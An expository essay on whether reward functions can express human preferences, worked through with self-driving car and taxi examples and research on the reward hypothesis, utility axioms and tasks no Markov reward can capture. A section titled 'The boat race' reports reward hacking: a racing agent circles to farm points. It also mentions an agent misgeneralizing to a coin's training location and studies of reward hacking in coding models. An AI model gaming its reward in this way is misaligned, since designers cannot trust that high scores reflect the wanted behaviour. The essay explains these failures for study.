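# Can a reward function express what people want? Safe driving and the problem of specification

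## What a reward function is and what it means to express a preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a number, the reward. A designer supplies the rule that produces this number, called the reward function. In the standard setup, it is the only part of training that carries information about what people want. The rule is easy to write for a board game, where a win can earn 1 and a loss 0. It is harder to write for driving, because people want a car to arrive soon, hit nobody, obey the law and not frighten its passengers, and they have no ready formula for weighing these goals against each other.

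Researchers disagree about whether a single number can express what people want. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that in general it can't, and that an agent should receive a separate number for each objective. Others hold that a suitable reward function exists and that the difficulty is finding it.

### A short trip in numbers

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. For a self-driving car, the agent is the driving software, so the environment includes the brakes and tyres as well as the street. At each step, the agent receives a state (the information it may use about the current situation) and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward.

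A car has to drive to a station past one traffic light. Each step before the station gives a reward of −1, and pulling in at the station gives +10. The car drives up to the light, waits one step while it is red, crosses on green and pulls in. Its rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +10. The full sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

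G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the trip's return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. If the light had been green on arrival, the car would have saved a step and the return would have been 6.20.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "stop at red, go at green". Since the agent doesn't control the light, one policy can lead to different trajectories, and the policy's expected return is the average of their returns, weighted by how likely each trajectory is. If the light is red on half of all mornings, the example policy has an expected return of 5.39. Training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

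Most of the theory concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. A fine for crossing on red is Markov if the state includes the colour of the light, but a fine for the third hard braking of the trip is Markov only if the designer adds a braking counter to the state. Adding memory in this way is called state augmentation, and it can make learning harder. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards over whole histories are a doubtful target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

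### The reward hypothesis, and a different claim about intelligence

In 2004 Sutton proposed what is now known as the reward hypothesis. In the wording examined in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), it holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. This statement is informal, and whether it holds depends on how its terms are made precise. Bowling and colleagues therefore work out which conditions a set of preferences must meet for a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step, to represent it. They neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. A workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, rejects it on the ground that some natural tasks have no scalar Markov reward. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both find limits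 on Markov rewards. A reward that can depend on the entire past can express much more.

This hypothesis is easily confused with a later one. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that reward is enough for intelligence, meaning that abilities such as perception, language and social skill can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew and colleagues confirm from the wording that the four mean a single number, and they dispute that part. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the earlier hypothesis, which is about whether a number can represent a goal, from this one about where intelligence comes from.

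The work of the computer scientist John McCarthy connects the two hypotheses. He defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues observe that anyone who accepts both this definition and Sutton's hypothesis should conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Sutton's earlier hypothesis is the one that matters for safe driving, because one can believe that maximising some reward would produce a very clever driver and still doubt that anyone knows which reward matches the wishes of passengers and pedestrians.

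### Three senses of "express"

In one version of the station example, the light is always red for one step when the car arrives. People would most like the car to wait, but they would rather it stayed parked at home than drove through the red light. A parked car earns 0 at every step. The returns depend on how much the designer subtracts for crossing on red.

| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
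|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for green | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Cross on red | 6.20 | 1.70 | −2.80 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, crossing on red is best because it saves a step. A penalty of 5 makes waiting best. This reward expresses the task in the weakest sense, because the wanted policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return.

That requirement is very easy to meet. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that some Markov reward meets it for every policy that always picks the same action in the same state. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the wanted policy would do, and 0 otherwise. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little to learn. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals by behaviour reduces the agent's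 intelligence to carrying out a policy someone else has worked out.

With a penalty of 5, crossing on red returns 1.70 and staying parked returns 0, so the reward ranks these two bad options in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter definition, under which a reward function expresses a task only if expected return ranks all policies in the desired order. The penalty of 10 does this for the three policies in the table.

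The ranking of policies nobody wants matters because training rarely reaches the best policy. A toy problem with 20 states and 3 actions already has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, policies that fix one action per state, and real traffic has far more states. A learning algorithm makes changes that raise the return and stops when time or computing power runs out. If it has not yet tried waiting at the light, then under the penalty of 5 it will switch from staying parked to driving through red, because that raises the return. If training stops there, the car will endanger people at the crossing, even though waiting would have scored higher. Skalse and Abate make the same point about robotics, where finding the globally best policy is usually not feasible, so the reward has to correctly rank the mediocre policies that training does find.

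Abel and colleagues reach a similar position using a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that idles at the start from one that walks into the fire. They therefore define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. For each type, they find some tasks that no Markov reward captures.

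In the most demanding sense, a reward function expresses a preference only if it gives the right ranking in every environment. Suppose the light on another street stays red for eight steps instead of one. Waiting returns −3.03, while crossing on red still returns −2.80 and staying parked still returns 0. The penalty of 10, which got the whole order right on the first street, now ranks waiting last.

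Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments while no single reward function works in all of them. This result matters for any car that drives beyond the streets it was trained on. Abel and colleagues take it to mean that the designer needs to know exactly where the agent will operate. Skalse and Abate add that building a separate reward for each environment takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and the appeal of reinforcement learning was supposed to be that the agent could manage without such knowledge.

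### Writing the reward down

The failure on the street with the long light came from badly chosen numbers and does not show that the preference is inexpressible. If the parked car also receives −1 per step, staying at home forever returns −10. If the penalty for crossing on red rises to 20, crossing on red returns −11.8. Waiting through k red steps returns 20 × 0.9^(k+2) − 10, which is above −10 for every k, so the wanted order holds however long the light stays red.

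If a traffic light breaks and never turns green, most people would want the car to check both ways and creep across. Under the new reward, though, the car gets more reward by waiting indefinitely. The designer can fix this too, by adding "the light is broken" to the state and waiving the penalty in that case, but will then run into another situation they didn't anticipate.

Expressiveness concerns whether any reward function of a given kind represents the preference. Specification means finding that function and writing it down. Abel and colleagues separate the two with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what the task is, then looks for a reward that conveys it to Bob. For small environments, they give an efficient algorithm that returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the task as input, and no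 one has one for driving. They also call reward "notoriously hard to specify" and borrow an example about household robots, the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build this gap into their model by assuming that a true reward function represents the designer's preferences but is too complex to codify, so the agent maximises a proxy. (Their function scores a whole outcome instead of a single step, so decision theorists would call it a utility function.) They measure, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true function, and show that a designer who conveys preferences in a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits. Their main result concerns agents that can find the best policy for whatever reward function they are given, which are far more capable than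 a car that has trouble with a traffic light. Their framing is still useful here because they assume that a reward function can express the designer's preferences, and show that maximising a proxy can still lead to bad outcomes.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, according to Abel and Ho (2026) in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They borrow a distinction from linguistics, where syntax is the form of an expression and semantics is its meaning. Rewards and the rules for adding them up are part of the form of a goal, and the goal's meaning is the preference over policies that they determine. Two different reward functions can therefore express the same preference, much as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" describe nearly the same goal.

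In the version of the car trip with a penalty of 5, doubling every reward doubles every return, so the order of the returns stays the same. Adding 1 to every reward changes the order. The parked car then collects 1 at every step forever, for a return of 10, while the car that waits at the light gets a return of 8.02 because its trip ends. The best policy is now to stay at home. This fits the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, in which the reward function representing a given preference is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number.

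Abel and Ho apply the distinction to reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra reward along the way so that it learns faster. Their example is a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for each day she beats the previous day's time. If she loses no reward for slipping back, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days. The bonus leaves the original goal intact only if it is a difference in "potential", a measure of how far along she is, so that she loses as much reward for falling back as she gained for advancing. Abel and Ho also remark that expressiveness is only one criterion for choosing how to represent a goal. Markov rewards are popular largely because they are easy to compute with.

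### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of this kind of loop. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

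This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way its designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behavior to faulty reward shaping, since the points for targets changed which policy was optimal. A reward of 1 for crossing the finish line, discounted so that an early finish counts for more, would have ranked racing above circling. The boat is therefore poor evidence that one number cannot express what people want from a race. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are similarly benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Research on reward hacking has since spread to language models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on a test set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, where reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the group had expected.

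Agents can also learn the wrong behavior from a good reward. In one video game, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else.

One way to tell these failures apart is to compare the return of what the car did with the return of what people wanted it to do, using the reward as written. If the wanted behaviour scores higher, the reward ranked the two correctly and the agent learned the wrong thing. If the unwanted behaviour scores at least as high, the next step is to look for another reward function, using the same state information, that ranks the two correctly along with everything else people care about. If one exists, the designer wrote the wrong reward. Otherwise, rewards of that kind cannot represent the preference.

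## An airport taxi: the argument that a suitable reward exists

Bowling and colleagues test the reward hypothesis on a self-driving taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university. The taxi should balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Driving faster saves time, but it uses more energy and makes a crash more likely, so somebody has to decide how to trade these goals off against each other. There are two quick arguments that a suitable reward function exists, although it seems unlikely that a single number could capture all of these goals. Both arguments work however many things people want from the taxi.

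### Paying the taxi to copy an ideal driver

The first argument uses the reward that Skalse and Abate describe. Here, the reward is 1 for each action an ideal driver would take and 0 for any other action. On a trip of 100 steps, a taxi that always copies the ideal driver gets a total reward of 100, and no other way of driving gets more.

This copying reward requires the designer to know the right actions in advance, and it also ranks imperfect drivers badly. A taxi that copies the ideal driver on 99 of 100 steps but fails to brake for a pedestrian on the other earns 99, while a taxi that presses the pedals very slightly too hard at every step but hurts nobody earns 0. The designer could give partial credit for actions close to the ideal ones, but would then need to specify which differences matter, which again means weighing safety against time and energy.

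The same construction works for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that equals 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The article reports this as part of an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who concluded that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour. A drunk driver also maximises a reward for driving exactly as that driver does. If "a suitable reward exists" means only that the right behaviour is optimal under some reward, the claim is true of safe driving for the same reason that it is true of twitching.

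### Paying for each gain in utility

A more informative argument starts from a utility function, which scores whole histories instead of single actions. (A history here is everything that has happened on the trip so far.) Each time the taxi takes a step, the designer pays it the resulting change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step, and h·t is the history with t added at the end. One trip might go like this:

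| History so far | Utility | Reward for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | |
| Taxi picks up the passenger | 2 | 2 |
| Taxi then crosses the city safely | 5 | 3 |
| Taxi then drops the passenger at the university | 12 | 7 |

The rewards add up to 12, the utility of the whole trip. In (2 − 0) + (5 − 2) + (12 − 5), every intermediate utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last and the first are left. The same cancellation happens whatever the utilities are, so maximising expected total reward is the same as maximising expected utility. This requires the sum to be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same rewards add up to 10.37.

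Unlike the copying reward, this difference reward ranks both good and bad trips correctly, provided the utilities do. But it is usually not a Markov reward. Suppose the passenger asks to stop at a pharmacy and the taxi agrees. If the taxi forgets and drives straight to the university, the reward for the drop-off might be 1 instead of 7, even though the car is at the same kerb doing the same thing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use keeping a promise as an example of a preference that extends over time, which reward functions cannot easily express unless the designer builds the relevant history into the state.

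Tracking one promise requires only a small addition to the state. But in general the difference reward may depend on every detail of the past, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who hands out the rewards, may be unable to compute it. Even a toy taxi with 10 possible observations and 3 actions has 30 possible observation-action pairs at each step. Over 20 steps that gives 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible histories, too many for anyone to fill in a table of their utilities.

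### Where the utilities come from

The difference reward also assumes that people's wishes about taxi trips can be expressed as numerical utilities. The standard justification is a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It starts from preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. Lotteries suit driving because choosing a route doesn't guarantee a particular trip. Taking the motorway might mean a 90 percent chance of a 20-minute trip and a 10 percent chance of sitting in a jam. If the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, then some utility function represents them.

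Completeness requires a passenger to be able to compare any two lotteries. Given a calm trip of 25 minutes and a jerky one of 20, the passenger must prefer one or find them equally good. A passenger who has no view about which is better does not satisfy completeness.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. A passenger who prefers the motorway to the coast road, the coast road to the city streets, and the city streets to the motorway has no best route. If they would pay 10 cents for each switch to a route they prefer, a taxi company could charge them 30 cents for three switches that return them to their original route.

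Independence says that adding the same possibility to two options should not change which one a person prefers. A passenger who prefers the motorway to the city streets should still prefer it after learning that, whichever they choose, there is a 30 percent chance of a closure that will send the taxi round the ring road instead. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the outcome is already settled but nobody has seen it. If the road is closed, the passenger's choice makes no difference, and if it is open, the motorway is better. The argument is persuasive, but Bowling and colleagues mention that this axiom was the one that made people sceptical of the original theorem. A limit on the taxi's overall crash risk can violate it.

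Suppose a passenger prefers a 20-minute trip to a 30-minute trip, and either one to a fatal crash. Continuity requires that there be some crash probability at which the passenger is indifferent between a guaranteed 30-minute trip and a gamble between the 20-minute trip and the crash. Someone who would refuse the gamble whenever the crash risk is above zero violates the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that without Continuity, the other axioms lead to a list of rewards in order of priority instead of a single number.

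The break-even points turn a ranking into numbers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the usual construction, which sets the utility of the best outcome to 1, the worst to 0, and anything in between to its break-even probability. Suppose the passenger would accept a crash risk of at most one in a million to save the ten minutes. The quick trip then has a utility of 1, the crash 0, and the slow trip 0.999999.

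These numbers are easier to read after rescaling. The theorem allows this because adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no preference. After multiplying by ten million, the slow trip is worth 10 points less than the quick one, or one point per minute of delay, and the crash is worth 10 million points less. The passenger therefore treats a fatal crash as being as bad as 10 million minutes of delay, or about 19 years.

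The difference reward requires no assumptions beyond the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues say that their version of the reward hypothesis then holds trivially, as long as the reward can depend on the entire history.

### A fifth axiom, so that the reward can forget

A Markov reward needs one more condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns whether one future's advantage over another changes when something else happens first.

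A ranking can express how much better one outcome is than another if it includes lotteries. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). A fair coin flip between A and D is therefore exactly as good as one between B and C, and a person can report being indifferent between the two flips without using numbers. Weighted coins can express "twice as much" or "nine tenths as much" in the same way.

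Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t placed in front of it. The axiom states that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the gap between them by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. In terms of coins, with ~ meaning "exactly as good as" and γ short for γ(t):

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B  ~  1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

Let A be a smooth trip worth 12, B a trip through heavy traffic worth 2, and t a minute's wait at the taxi rank, with a reward of −1. If γ is 1, both coins are fair. One gives either a wait and then the smooth trip, worth 11, or heavy traffic straight away, worth 2. The other gives either a wait and then heavy traffic, worth 1, or the smooth trip straight away, worth 12. Both average 6.5. The passenger has a one-in-two chance of waiting with either coin, and under the axiom they should not care which trip the wait delays.

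If γ is 0.9, waiting first makes the smooth trip worth −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8 and the trip through traffic worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The gap shrinks from 10 to 9, and the axiom still holds.

The promise about the pharmacy violates the axiom. Driving straight to the university is better than making a detour unless the taxi has agreed to stop, in which case the detour is better. The earlier step therefore reverses the gap between the two futures, and multiplying the gap by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it. To fix this, the designer can add "stop promised" to the state, so that trips with and without an outstanding promise count as different futures from the start. Some of Abel and colleagues' examples of tasks that no Markov reward captures violate the same axiom.

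Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already proposed a similar condition, called memorylessness, under which a person comparing two futures from the same state can ignore how they reached it. Their version also allows a step to multiply the value of everything after it by more than 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that if their own axiom allows this too, it is equivalent to memorylessness when combined with their other four axioms.

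### The Markov Reward Theorem

The main result of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that expected utility matches the preferences, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h that could follow it. In words, a trip is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

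The core of the proof is short. The four older axioms provide u, scaled so that doing nothing is worth 0. The reward for a step is defined as the utility of a history that consists of that step alone, r(t) = u(t). Now apply the fifth axiom with the history h as A and the empty history as B. The two coins must have equal utility, so

u(t·h)/(1+γ) = u(t)/(1+γ) + γu(h)/(1+γ)

and multiplying through by 1 + γ gives the equation above. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

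For the trip worth 12, with no discounting, the formula starts from the last step. The drop-off alone is worth 7, the city crossing and the drop-off together are worth 3 + 7 = 10, and the whole trip is worth 2 + 10 = 12. The rewards are the same as before, but each is now assigned to a step regardless of what came earlier. If the passenger had waited ten minutes for the pickup, the drop-off would still earn 7.

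In most applications, the designer picks a discount factor such as 0.9, often because it helps training. Under the theorem, however, the discount factor depends on the preferences, as the rewards do, and it may vary from step to step. If waiting one minute at the taxi rank has a value of −1 and waiting two minutes has a value of −1.9, then the discount factor γ for waiting is 0.9, and a designer who uses 0.99 misrepresents those preferences.

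This also suggests a way to build the reward, and Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for it. The algorithm sorts a set of very short histories by preference, finds break-even points by repeatedly narrowing down a probability, and calculates the rewards and discounts from them. The toy taxi with 30 possible steps needs only 61 histories: the empty one, each step done once, and each step done twice. The fifth axiom accounts for the entire reduction from 3.5 × 10²⁹. But the algorithm requires preferences that are already known to satisfy the axioms, and a real taxi has far more than 30 possible steps. A camera with just 1,000 black-or-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different images. The designer of a real taxi has to choose a formula that covers all of them, and the algorithm doesn't help with that choice.

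Because one might object that a taxi has no preferences of its own, Bowling and colleagues give a second version of the result for goals that belong to a designer. The designer has their own stream of observations, which may include things the agent cannot see. For example, the taxi's operator might learn from a complaint that a passenger felt sick, even though the car's sensors did not detect it. If the operator's preferences over these observations satisfy the axioms, a suitable reward exists, but someone or something with access to the observations has to compute it and send it to the taxi.

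### How much does this concede?

The theorem is a strong reply to the claim that safety, time and energy are too different to fit into one number. Having several objectives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward. Anyone who thinks that no scalar Markov reward could represent what people want from the taxi has to name an axiom that those people's preferences violate, or dispute how Bowling and colleagues set up the problem. Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the agent a separate number for each objective. This can represent more goals, but according to Bowling and colleagues, the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms.

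The theorem is much less help in building a taxi. The passenger who equates a fatal crash with 10 million minutes of delay satisfies all five axioms, but so could one who equates it with 10,000 minutes, about a week. A suitable reward function exists for each, but the second would produce a taxi that nobody should allow on the road. Bowling and colleagues ask "how precisely do we make these trade-offs", but their theorem takes the answer as given.

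The preferences must also rank lotteries over every finite history, including histories that no taxi will ever encounter, and they must exist before anyone writes a reward. A designer who had such a ranking would already have done most of the work of specification.

The older four axioms also rule out little when the utilities apply to whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any record of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that record above all others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a problem for working out what people want by watching them. The same few trips fit a driver who values safety and a driver who wanted only to make exactly those trips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a utility function can exist and still be too hard to use. Their example is a person who prefers road networks in which a salesman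 can visit every town without travelling more than a certain distance. Checking whether a large network qualifies can take an impractical amount of computation, so the person may be unable to tell which of two networks they prefer.

So a suitable reward can exist even if the designer doesn't know how to specify it. This fits the view that the difficulty lies in writing the reward down, but supports that view less than it may seem to, because the existence claim holds only for preferences that satisfy the axioms.

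### Preferences with gaps in them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that human preferences satisfy the axioms, especially Completeness. They argue that some options are good or bad in such different ways that it makes no sense to call either one better. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may have a preferential gap, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

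Slightly improving one of two options can show whether a person who cannot choose between them is indifferent or has incomplete preferences. Suppose a passenger cannot choose between the calm 25-minute trip and the jerky 20-minute one. If they found the two equally good, they should prefer the calm trip once it is shortened to 24 minutes. If they still cannot choose, they were not indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite studies by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what such people want.

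A defender of the axioms can reply that people with gaps in their preferences are open to exploitation. Suppose the passenger has booked the 24-minute calm trip. The company offers to swap it for the jerky trip, and since the passenger prefers neither, they may agree. The company then offers to swap the jerky trip for the 25-minute calm one, and they may agree again. They end up with a plainly worse trip than the one they booked.

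But the passenger can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this answer to Thornley and a formal version of it to Petersen. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that arguments from exploitation, unlike the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, need substantive assumptions that may well be false. The passenger's rule seems enough to show that a person can have incomplete preferences without being foolish, so it would be wrong to dismiss such preferences as mistakes that a designer should correct.

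The taxi still has to act at every junction. If it maximises a single number, it will resolve each gap in people's preferences one way, and a whole fleet will resolve it the same way thousands of times a day. Suppose a town has not decided whether saving passengers a minute justifies sending taxis down a quiet residential street. A scalar reward will produce a firm policy anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system with complete preferences might reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have decided which they prefer.

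Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own account, however, makes the taxi one of the easier cases. They argue that people are typically willing to trade their values off against each other in a particular context, even if they refuse to in general, and they count self-driving cars among the systems with a local scope. That seems right for time and energy, since people already pay money for both. It's less clear for injuries, especially to pedestrians who never agreed to the trade. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that the alternatives have drawbacks. Much of a reward function's practical value comes from being compact. A list of comparisons between possible futures could leave some pairs unranked, but it would be huge and would give little guidance in a new situation.

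### Preferences that contradict each other

Over decades, psychologists including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people do not behave as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require. People respond to how a question is worded, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge small probabilities. These tendencies all matter for driving, where the worst outcomes are very rare.

Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. Someone who reads messages at the wheel can still sincerely want to arrive without hitting anyone, and the designer of a safe taxi should represent that wish rather than the person's driving. This answers the evidence about behaviour well, and it is also a reason not to infer a reward from human drivers without allowing for their mistakes.

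This reply works less well if the stated goals are inconsistent. A passenger might accept a route described as 99.9999 percent safe but refuse the same route described as having a one in a million chance of killing them, which leaves the designer no consistent statement to copy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences as needed from their reasons and values, instead of looking them up, which would help explain why the wording matters. The reply also doesn't address gaps, since a person with no preference has nothing to state. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result presumes that "all goals and purposes can be rationally expressed".

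### An objection from biology

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but dispute how widely it applies. They argue that living things have goals that violate two of the axioms, and say that they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

Their case against Completeness is that evolution produces organisms for different ways of life, such as grass and grasshoppers, with no fact about which is better. This doesn't much weaken the argument about the taxi. The axiom concerns the preferences of someone who has a goal, and it isn't obvious that evolution has preferences at all. We can say how one taxi should drive to the university without ranking every possible kind of vehicle.

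Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. They trace animals' rewards to the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within survivable bounds, and from there to evolution. An engineer gives the taxi its reward, so this part of their critique is more about whether the taxi is an agent in its own right than about whether its reward can be good.

Their case against Independence is more relevant. They grant that a formula can combine many drives, and that the state can include weights that change with the circumstances. The difficulty is with drives that set a limit to stay within instead of a quantity to increase, as when an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set level. A taxi company that wants the quickest trips possible within a fixed limit on crash risk has the same kind of goal, and Bowling and colleagues agree that such goals can violate both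 Independence and Continuity.

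## Two-choice tasks that no Markov reward can capture

In the taxi example, the state had to include a record of the promise to stop at a pharmacy. Abel and colleagues show that much smaller tasks can also need this kind of memory. Their simplest example has two states and two actions.

### Three ways to write down a task

Abel and colleagues treat the environment, including its states and discount factor, as fixed, and consider only policies that always pick the same action in the same state. The designer can describe a task in three ways.

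A set of acceptable policies divides all policies into good and bad. On a strict reading, a reward expresses the set if all good policies tie for the highest expected return and every bad policy gets less. On a looser reading, good policies may have different expected returns, as long as each has a higher return than every bad policy.

An ordering of policies can have more than two levels and can leave some pairs unranked. An ordering of trajectories ranks individual runs of a fixed length. For example, it can rank runs that safely reach the goal in under thirty steps above runs that only reach an intermediate point in under twenty.

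One small example is enough for Abel and colleagues to prove that each type includes tasks no Markov reward can express.

### The arithmetic

The states are "first" and "second", and the actions are 1 and 2. Policy 12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and V₁₂ is its return. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so policies 12 and 21 are good, and 11 and 22 are bad.

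Suppose the actions have no effect on which state comes next. A policy's return is then the sum of what it earns in the first state and what it earns in the second. If x₁ and x₂ are the discounted earnings from each action in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ are those in the second, then

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁) = (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂) = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If the designer makes both good policies optimal with a return of 10, the bad policies' returns must also add up to 20. Neither can exceed 10, so both equal 10, and all four policies are optimal. The looser reading, which only requires both good policies to beat both bad ones, fails too. The good policies' returns would then have a larger sum than the bad policies' returns, but the two sums must be equal.

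When actions do affect the next state, the two sums can differ, but the task is still inexpressible. Abel and colleagues use the fact that an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. Getting from 21 to 12 takes two changes, and the policy in between is either 11 or 22. So if 12 is optimal, one of the bad policies does at least as well as 21. The task remains inexpressible even if the designer can choose the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions.

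### Two barriers on a road

In a constructed driving version, a car has to pass two barriers at a roadworks site and can go left or right of each. The road narrows to a single lane between the barriers, so the car reaches the second barrier in the same position whichever side it took at the first. Workers at the second barrier see which side the car took at the first, assume it will take the same side again, and step into the opposite side. The car can safely go left twice or right twice, but switching sides endangers the workers. The state specifies only which barrier is next.

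The table shows the undiscounted returns from two attempts at a reward.

| Policy | Safe? | Left pays 5, right pays 0 | Both sides pay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Right, right | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Left, right | No | 5 | 10 |
| Right, left | No | 5 | 10 |

A designer can make "left, left" the best policy by rewarding left, and the workers are safe if the car follows it. But by the same arithmetic, any reward that ranks "left, left" above both dangerous policies must rank "right, right" below them. Suppose a lorry blocks the left side of the first barrier. The car goes right, and at the second barrier it gets a reward of 5 for going left and 0 for going right, so it switches sides and drives at the workers. Different numbers wouldn't help, because any reward that makes "left, left" the only best policy must give more for left at the second barrier.

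A Markov reward can capture some tasks under the looser reading but not under the strict one. If "right, right" were the only dangerous policy, a reward of 5 for each left would give the three safe policies returns of 10, 5 and 5, and the dangerous one 0. No reward would satisfy the strict reading, because any reward that made the three safe policies tie would give the dangerous one the same return.

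Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, then a path that mixes up and right moves is also optimal. Their summary of the work for a general audience describes a robot that has to go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is correct depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't contain that information.

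### What goes wrong, according to Bowling and colleagues

Abel and colleagues' second kind of counterexample is a task that specifies what the agent should do in a state it never reaches. No reward can favour the specified action, since the agent never gets the chance to take it. Bowling and colleagues respond that this task breaks their assumption that people compare policies by the histories they produce. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce identical histories. This seems a fair reason to set the example aside. If a car has any chance of ending up on a certain street, a reward can distinguish good driving there from bad.

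The task with two actions is a more serious problem. Bowling and colleagues show that it violates their fifth axiom, as the promise about the pharmacy did. At the second barrier, going left is better than going right if the car has just gone left, and worse if it has just gone right. Wanting the car to stay on one side isn't irrational, so the problem is that the state omits something people care about.

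### A program that finds the reward

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each pair of state and action. Each weight is the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later times discounted. The weights don't depend on the rewards, so a designer can calculate them first and treat the rewards as unknowns. Each requirement that one policy have a higher expected return than another is then a linear inequality, and linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, can find rewards that satisfy them all.

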